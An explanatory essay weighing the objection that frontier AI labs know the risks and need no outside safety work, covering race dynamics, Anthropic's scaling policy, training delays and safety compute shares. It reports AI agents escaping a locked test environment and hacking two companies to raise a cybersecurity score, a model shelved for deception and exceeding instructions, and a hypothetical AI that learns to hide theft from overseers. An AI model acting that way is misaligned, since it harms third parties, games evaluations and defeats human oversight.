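# The objection that AI labs know the risks and will handle them

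## What the objection claims

Some people accept that advanced AI could do enormous harm but see no need for anyone outside the AI companies to work on preventing it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals employ many of the leading experts. Their executives talk about the dangers in public, and they would suffer along with everyone else if something went badly wrong. On this view, the companies will deal with the problem, and an academic or a charity working on it is at best duplicating their effort.

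Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, defended most of this reasoning in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Zuckerberg replied on social media that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace needed to train its models safely, and can take its own steps to do so, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He mentioned legal liability, and pointed out that Meta had held back its own Muse agent for several months over safety and security. He also wrote that people will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so labs have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned", meaning more inclined to do what people intend, as quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide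 slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said the same day that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

Zuckerberg was arguing against a coordinated slowdown, and Huang against new laws as well. Neither claimed that outside researchers are useless, but anyone who accepts their picture is close to accepting the objection.

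In this debate, a lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, graded nine of them in July: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI; the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek; and the French company Mistral. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published a safety policy by 2025, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia but not Mistral or the three Chinese companies.

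Safety work is research, testing and oversight meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Inside a lab, staff test new models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make models behave as intended, and monitor them in use. In outside safety work, academics, nonprofits, evaluators and government bodies that no lab employs or directs do much of the same work and also scrutinize the labs.

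### A short answer for newcomers

AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site written by specialists and volunteers. Its page *Are Google, OpenAI, etc. aware of the risk?* mostly answers yes. It says that the major companies are thinking about the risk, that OpenAI's founders set it up specifically to counter the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that former OpenAI employees started Anthropic to focus on safety. According to the page, the arguments about risk have convinced many people at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, and few people at these organisations genuinely oppose safety research, though some call it premature.

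As further evidence, the writers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google Brain (now part of Google DeepMind), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote together, and a 2023 public statement about the risk of extinction, which leaders and employees of the companies signed. But they say that, as of 2024, most of these organisations' effort went into capabilities research, the work of making AI models able to do more.

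Only that last sentence of the answer counts against the objection, and the writers don't develop it. Everything before it supports the idea that the labs are aware of the risks, although founding aims are weak evidence about a company that has since grown large and commercial. The writers don't mention competition between labs or the case for outside oversight, which other critics raise in reply to the objection.

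### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. The labs know the risks of advanced AI.
2. Whoever knows a risk and would suffer from it will act on it.
3. The labs have the means to act adequately.
4. If the labs act adequately, outside work adds nothing.

The objection's conclusion is that outside safety work is unnecessary. AISafety.info supports the first premise, but its remark about capabilities research raises doubt about whether the labs' action is adequate. Zuckerberg's post defends the second and third premises. His appeal to customers identifies a motive for labs to act, but only on faults that customers would notice.

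This is the strong version of the objection. If any one premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows, and a single outside result that the labs needed and lacked would refute the fourth premise. A more cautious person would hold a weak version, that outside work adds something but too little to be worth the effort. This is the version that matters for somebody choosing a career. A few counterexamples would not refute it, because it is a claim about amounts. Answering it requires estimating how much another outside researcher or donation achieves, compared with what the same person or money could do elsewhere.

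This objection is easy to confuse with several similar ones. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, includes a "crowded field" argument that enough people already work on the problem. This resembles the weak version of the objection, but it counts everyone in the field and doesn't depend on special trust in the labs. The page also includes a "safety by default" argument that AI engineers will work hard to prevent failures that are bad for everyone, as engineers already do with bridges. A third, the "non-deployment" argument, is that people could build dangerous systems but would choose not to, since safe ones are not much harder to make. Someone who trusts the labs may borrow from the last two arguments, but they can also think safety is extremely hard and still expect the labs to manage it.

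The first premise is about "the labs", so it also has to be true of every company able to build a dangerous system, including the least worried. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would affect people beyond that company and its customers, so concern among Anthropic's staff alone is not enough.

### Three senses of "know"

Knowing a risk can mean having heard the arguments for it, believing them, or understanding the danger well enough to measure and prevent it. The first premise is easiest to defend if knowing means only having heard the arguments, but the later premises require belief and understanding as well. An executive who has heard a warning and thinks it silly has no reason to act on it, and one who believes it but can't measure the danger can't tell whether the company has done enough.

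Nearly all lab leaders who speak in public have heard the arguments about AI risk, including those who dismiss them. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and says that large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller rivals, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is harder to tell what DeepSeek's leaders have heard. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and Beijing has told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so their silence is poor evidence that they don't know the arguments.

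Belief varies much more. The best-known evidence of belief is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories held that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The nonprofit published it on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed, as did two co-founders of xAI and the chief technology officer of Microsoft. No executive from Meta signed, which the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, called notable.

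Signing the one-sentence statement committed the lab leaders to little, because it contains no probability, date or promise to act. But some of them were warning about AI years before they had a chatbot to sell, which is evidence against the idea that they invented the danger to advertise their products. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world. Altman's tone has since softened. In 2023 he urged the US Senate to license AI developers, but by 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" and writing that life through the coming transformation would feel "impressive but manageable". Amodei's warnings have grown stronger, and he now puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%.

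The table gives the public position of each lab's leaders, as the Future of Life Institute described it in July 2026, and the grade the institute's seven outside reviewers gave the company for "existential safety". The grade covers the company's strategy for extreme risks, monitoring and control of its own models, technical safety research, and support for research elsewhere.

| Lab | Leaders' public position on extreme risk | Existential safety grade |
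|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frequent and increasingly sharp warnings | D+ |
| OpenAI | Occasional warnings, milder than in 2023 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Regular warnings from DeepMind's leaders; Google's chief executive dwells on benefits | D |
| Meta | Long dismissive; more attention to catastrophic risk since 2025 | F |
| xAI | Musk warns often; the company itself does not | F |
| Z.ai | Chief executive signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence | F |
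| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely speaks on the subject | F |
| DeepSeek | Chief executive silent; some staff have begun to engage | F |
| Mistral | Dismissive | F |

Belief in the risks extends well below the executive level. In July 2026 employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that by the next day there were more than 1,200, including senior executives. Signatories choose themselves, so we can't infer from the list what a typical employee thinks. The request is still awkward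 for the objection, which depends on people at the labs handling the problem, because some of those people were asking for help.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose name is on the list, resigned and warned in September that AI companies are "gambling with our lives".

### Meta's change of position

For years Meta was the obvious counterexample to the first premise. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed leaders' statements and judged that Zuckerberg and his chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, offered the strongest counter-narrative to existential risk among the major companies. LeCun dismissed the worry as "complete B.S.", and Meta's president of global affairs likened the discussion to a "moral panic". Zuckerberg was more careful. He thought concern about bioweapons made sense and worried about an untrustworthy government or company getting very strong AI, but he classed deception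 by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks". Meta's leaders had heard the arguments about AI risk but did not believe the ones about loss of control, or at least not enough to treat it as pressing.

By late 2026 that description is out of date. LeCun left in November 2025. Before joining Meta, Alexandr Wang, who now leads its superintelligence work, co-wrote a paper that treats superintelligence as a national security matter. The company's revised safety framework has provisions on loss of control. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier". Meta also rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, though its grade for existential safety is still an F.

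Zuckerberg himself has changed his position less. Fortune (2026) reported that in a long essay in August 2026 he stressed the danger of advanced AI being controlled by a select few companies, institutions or governments. Yet in his September post he also described putting most computing power towards serving people, "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems), as one of the best ways to develop AI safely. That advice is hard to make sense of unless the race is dangerous. Later that month he still maintained that a worried company can pause on its own, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Meta's leadership, which used to reject much of the first premise, now accepts more of it and argues from the second and third.

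### Understanding the danger

No lab knows the risks in the third sense of "know". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for the most extreme risks, and that these three outscored the other labs only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. The danger thresholds in the labs' published frameworks are rarely numerical, so it is hard to tell when a model has crossed one. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from the research nonprofit MIRI, argues that five of these frameworks fall short of the risk assessment expected in mature fields, where the worst accident is far smaller than human extinction and the thing being assessed cannot subvert the test.

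Both organisations criticise the labs, and a company may have better plans than it publishes. MIRI infers that gaps in the documents reflect gaps in the plans. The Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and may undervalue things like safety culture that produce little documentation.

The labs' own admissions are harder to discount, because the companies have good reason to sound confident. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says, "We are not certain everything we believe is correct." In November 2025 the company added that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that "this requires more technical work". Hassabis has said it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be.

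On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a failure of this kind. Its AI agents had got out of a locked test environment and onto the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they then broke into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's staff knew that such agents could be dangerous, since they were testing hacking skill and had locked the environment, but the lock failed. OpenAI did make the incident public, and Altman said that it had forced the company to pause its own model training. That is some evidence for the second premise, that those who know a risk will act on it, though the pause came only after the break-ins.

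A defender of the objection can answer that nobody outside the labs understands the danger in this sense either, and that the labs are most likely to understand it first because they have the models and the computing power. That may well be right, but it turns the first premise into a forecast that the labs will learn enough in time. The fourth premise is also harder to believe while measuring and preventing the danger remain open research problems, since anyone with enough access to study the models could solve part of them.

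## Whether labs that know the risks are free to act on them

The objection's second premise is that people who know about a risk and would suffer from it will act on it. Defenders usually argue that lab leaders would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, so they have as much reason as anyone to prevent it. They also argue that unsafe products don't sell, which is the "natural incentive" Zuckerberg had in mind.

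### What customers notice

Market pressure does reduce many faults. Customers complain when a chatbot invents facts or insults them, and companies train their models to do it less. In the Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, explains where this process could go wrong. In his scenario, companies first sell AI for jobs like customer service. The models sometimes give false or dangerous advice, but this becomes rarer as the companies penalise it in training, and some observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety.

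Later in the story, companies tell far more capable AI systems to make money, and some of the systems break into bank accounts to do it. The companies respond as before, but training can only penalise the thefts that people discover. A model might learn not to steal, or only not to steal when it is likely to be caught. Reported incidents would fall in both cases, and a company could honestly tell its customers that the product was getting safer. Karnofsky adds that an AI system's behaviour while people are in control is poor evidence of how it would behave if they lost control, and nobody can run a clean test of that.

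The story is hypothetical and doesn't show that models will learn to hide things. But customers can only reward the behaviour they see, so the market gives a lab little reason to look for dangers that neither it nor its customers can detect. Legal liability, which Zuckerberg also mentioned, is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. The threat of damages therefore stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company.

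A company can survive even when its faults become public. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the examples of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX before crashes that killed 346 people. Both paid massive settlements and are still very large companies. The site's example from AI is xAI, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while a version of its chatbot was calling itself Hitler. These are a few chosen cases, so they don't show how often buyers punish carelessness.

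### Why fear of dying may not be enough

Self-preservation is the better of the two reasons because it doesn't depend on what customers notice. People do take risks with their own lives when the danger is distant and the rewards are close. But the bigger difficulty, which would remain even if every executive were perfectly rational, is that a lab's caution reduces only the risk from its own models. The careful lab's staff would still die if a rival's model caused the catastrophe.

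RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, uses rough numbers to show why a lab that knows the risks might not stop alone. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80% chance of things going right if they build the most advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Stopping alone would then raise their own chance of dying. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but the leaders of several labs can each believe that their own lab is the safest, and most of them must be wrong.

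An example with invented numbers shows how two labs can end up racing even when both know the odds. Each lab can go carefully or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, and if only one goes fast, it wins 90% of the time. Catastrophe follows 5% of careful wins and 15% of fast ones. Each lab values a safe win at 100, its rival building the technology without catastrophe at 40, and catastrophe at 0.

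If both labs are careful, each can expect a payoff of 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 66.5. A lab that goes fast against a careful rival can expect 0.9 × 0.85 × 100 from the races it wins and 0.1 × 0.95 × 40 from those it loses, for a total of 80.3. The table shows the payoffs for every combination, then recalculates them for a world in which 60% of fast wins end in catastrophe.

| This lab | Its rival | Payoff if 15% of fast wins are catastrophic | Payoff if 60% are |
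|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 80.3 | 39.8 |
| Careful | Fast | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| Fast | Fast | 59.5 | 28.0 |

At the 15% risk, a lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does. So both go fast, even though both know the risk and want to survive. Each gets a payoff of 59.5 instead of the 66.5 it would have had if both had been careful, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 15%. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

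At the 60% risk the dilemma disappears. Going fast against a careful rival now brings 39.8 instead of 66.5, so a lab that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too. But a lab that expects its rival to go fast still does slightly better by going fast (28 against 23.9), so each lab needs some assurance about the other. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds when about 30% to 72% of fast wins are catastrophic. Above that range, a lab does better by being careful even if its rival isn't.

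The more dangerous haste is, the less assurance a lab needs that its rival will be careful. If 35% of fast wins are catastrophic, a lab should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to be careful too. If 60% are catastrophic, a likelihood of a little over 13% is enough. So the self-preservation argument can work, provided that all the labs believe haste is very dangerous. If one lab believes the figure is 15%, it will go fast whatever its rival does, and a rival that believes the figure is 60% but knows the first lab will go fast will do better to go fast too. Labs differ widely in what they believe about the real risks, as their leaders' public statements show.

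How much each lab minds losing also matters. If each valued a rival's safe win at 77 instead of 40, its best response to a careful rival would be to be careful too, even at the 15% risk.

### What rivals know about each other

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more general race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing.

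Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when cutting precautions matters more than skill in determining who wins. They were surprised to find that the risk of disaster also rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

An example with two teams shows why. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum, meaning each team minds losing as much as disaster. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because if it chose a higher level, the other team could cut its own precautions and overtake it. The average lead is one third, so disaster follows two thirds of the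 time.

Real labs know a good deal about each other's capabilities, since they sell their models and publish test scores. But the race model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out agreements between teams, government intervention, and ways to make precautions slow development less. The harmful information in it is also about capability. In the two-lab example at the 60% risk, a lab benefits from knowing that its rival is taking precautions. Outsiders could provide that assurance and avoid the effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe if they could confirm a lab's precautions without revealing how advanced its next AI is.

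### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment, even if other labs didn't, if it couldn't put the necessary precautions in place in time. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the promise was part of its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched dangerous abilities in its models with the precautions each would require.

Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones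 would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic did keep some conditional promises, which in the two-lab example amount to being careful when it is well ahead or has assurance about its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

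One Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. This left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Some precautions were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

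Speaking for himself, Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change with more enthusiasm. He thought that to meet the old policy's later requirements on the likely timetable, Anthropic would have had to pause, potentially for years, or restrict its models so tightly that the effect was similar. He considered it a bad idea for Anthropic to do this alone, and expected most people to see a lone pause as crying wolf. He does not regard the race as a coordination problem, which puts him at odds with the wording of the policy he helped to write. But he also says that neither the old version nor the new one could keep risks low "on a voluntary basis". This is a serious concession against the objection, because he has worked on the problem inside a lab and favours giving the lab more flexibility.

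Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one of them recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments. Karnofsky replied that he had always described such policies as having escape clauses in case less careful rivals rushed ahead. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely sided with the critics. Even on Karnofsky's account, a company can revise a voluntary promise when keeping it would hurt its business. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

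### Models held back and training delayed

The labs have nevertheless held things back even when doing so put them at some disadvantage. Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed releasing its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI similarly confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had already described Astra as state of the art in several kinds of work, so it was giving up a product it could have sold.

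This is good evidence for the second premise. OpenAI looked for a dangerous fault, found it before customers did, and accepted a commercial cost. The case also answers part of Karnofsky's worry, because the fault was deception and the tests detected it. But customers would object to an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interest here matched the public's. The cost was also limited, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

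Anthropic's decision that autumn is harder to explain by the market. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The extra time was for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and customers couldn't have known about a flaw in a model that didn't exist yet.

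Anthropic has delayed one training run by six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic hasn't stopped the rest of its research, and other labs haven't stopped theirs.

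Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. If the wait applied throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, his median forecast is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The model behind these forecasts has many uncertain assumptions, but its estimates would have to be wrong by a large factor for a six-week training delay to add the years that Lifland and his colleagues think safety requires.

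Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that the announcement was so public that an employee would expose a sham. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors may have welcomed the caution or thought it would cost little, but we can't tell which from a few hours of trading.

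The labs therefore have some freedom to act alone. They can delay a release or a training run by weeks, and sometimes months, and still remain competitive. A pause of several years would mean giving up their place among the leading labs if rivals continued, and there is no record of a lab doing that.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a lab can change these incentives by its example. A careful company that succeeds commercially shows that safety is affordable. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Its practices also attract talented people, and competitors have to match them to keep up. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

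Amodei's best example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects with customers and the media, and argues that people underestimate these effects because they happen without any central plan.

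In the two-lab example, this argument means that haste gives less of an advantage than it seems to. If good staff and customers prefer the careful lab, the fast one might win much less than 90% of the time. If it would win less than about 58% of the time, each lab would do better to be careful whatever its rival did, even at the 15% risk. So the argument is coherent, and how far it works depends on the evidence.

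There is some evidence that one lab's safety policies can influence other labs and lawmakers. Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies have since added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also says the policies informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. The company is judging its own influence, and nobody can observe what its rivals would have done without it, but the timing of the frameworks fits its account.

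The practice of publishing a framework spread most clearly, along with some precautions that a company could take without much sacrifice. The promise to pause would have been a much harder test of the argument, and Anthropic itself backed away from it. Its policy now commits it to "make a significant effort" to match a competitor's better precaution if doing so would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the competitor. Even then, it won't necessarily delay a model, so a lab can keep up in this race to the top without ever losing much ground.

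Amodei acknowledges that a company does more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it is in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic thereby encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because the best current precautions are still "woefully inadequate", and points out that by Amodei's own account the method works to some extent from second place. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices show that the company is sincere, but they don't settle whether its presence at the front has improved safety enough to outweigh the acceleration it has caused.

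Amodei still calls the race to the top a powerful way to counteract commercial pressure, but he no longer relies on example alone. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow down together, with government support where the law makes that difficult. He wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July had already written that each company faces intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

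## How much the labs spend on safety and how ready they are

The labs have money, skilled staff and enormous computing power. The objection's third premise, that they have the means to act adequately, can still be false if they put too little of these resources into safety, or if the safety work they pay for isn't ready when dangerous models arrive.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic published one of the few figures on how much labs devote to safety. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute (the computing power used to train, study and run models) between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

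Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also published its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if the labs coordinated a slowdown, and that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor those numbers.

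A single week may not be typical, since a big training run can change the shares. The shares depend even more on the counting rules. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes strict rules that count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Safeguard classifiers, the programs that check customers' requests for misuse, go in a separate category.

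In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab's accounts, 64% of all compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to safeguard classifiers. The other research is then about 6% of the research total. If the lab counted its classifiers as safety research, the share would be 11%. If it also counted a tenth of its capabilities research as serving a safety purpose, the share would be 20%. One lab could therefore honestly report 6% or 20% for the same week, and if Anthropic used strict rules, Anthropic's 6% figure leaves out a good deal of useful work. But setting a target gives a lab a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without deliberate deception, and want labs to publish descriptions of a random sample of the projects they leave out of the capabilities total.

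Compute is also a poor measure of effort on safety, because work such as reading a model's transcripts or working out how an attack might unfold needs very few chips, while training a leading model takes vast numbers of them. A lab could have a fifth of its researchers on safety and still use only 6% of its research compute on it. Staff numbers would help, but the labs are reluctant to give them. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, Z.ai answered ten or more, in a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving their sizes.

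### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI promised a much larger share, pledging to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It set up a "Superalignment" team for the work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

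The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If its computing power grew at the same rate, it would have multiplied by 27 by 2026, and even the full pledge would give alignment less than 1% of the total.

OpenAI has since spread the work over several teams. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute in spring 2026, it listed eight subteams and projects, including one on automating alignment research and one on models that scheme against their developers. It also pointed to the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit side, which has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience". The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026, with AI resilience as a core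 focus. AI resilience includes independent testing and basic safety research, so some of the money should reach people outside the labs. But in the reply OpenAI didn't say how much of the $1 billion is for safety, and it made no new promise about its own compute.

### A small share of a large sum

Six per cent of a leading lab's research compute is a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026. If half of that was for research, and the July week was typical, safety work used about $300 million. This is more than two thirds of the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. The true figure could be higher. Gan cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. If that were true of Anthropic and all of it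 was research, safety's 6% would come to almost $440 million a quarter. Neither figure includes salaries.

Funding for outside safety work is harder to add up because it comes from charities, governments and sometimes the labs, but individual organisations are easy to compare. At $300 million a quarter, Anthropic would use $1.2 billion of compute a year on safety. A nonprofit with an annual budget of $10 million would have less than a hundredth of that. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion would also be less, even if all of it went to safety.

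This comparison supports the weak version of the objection, that outside work adds too little. Someone who wants to run large experiments on leading models will find far more resources inside a lab. But the comparison covers only total spending, and a small sum can be worth more than its share of the total if it pays for work that the labs neglect or can't credibly do on themselves.

It supports the third premise much less. On the same assumptions, Anthropic spent about $4.7 billion on its other research in those three months, or nearly $16 for every dollar of safety compute. Whether $300 million is reassuring depends on whether safety research is a fixed amount of work or has to keep up with constantly improving models. If the work is fixed, the labs' growth helps, because a constant 6% buys several times as much safety research every year, but if it has to keep up with the models, a constant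 share may only keep it from falling further behind.

### What share would be enough

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The 6% figure is a share of compute, not budget, but if it is even a rough guide to Anthropic's spending, the company is far short of a third.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, thinks the share of resources a lab devotes to safety matters more than the amount, and builds this view into a model of a single regulated lab. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, it progresses from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The risk of permanently losing human control builds up with every month a capable model is in use and with every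 increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that scales down all later risk, so it helps most when done early.

In the main comparison, a regulator moves compute from customers to safety, most heavily at the start. Customers get 11.5% less service over the 18 months, and capabilities arrive on the same dates as they would have otherwise. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51% if it started at 75%, and to 14% if it started at 25%.

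Although the two results look different, the extra safety research removes nearly half of the danger in both. If H is the total danger over the whole period, so that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), then H falls from about 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from about 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

The 75% and the 25% are Gan's assumptions, and he describes the model's results as "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments". Nobody has measured how much a given amount of compute improves safety. If current methods can't control superhuman systems at all, giving those methods more compute would achieve little, and if safety research turns out to be easy, 5% might be plenty. The model does show that a lab could be spending much less on safety than it should without anyone there being ignorant or reckless. It also leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe in the worse case.

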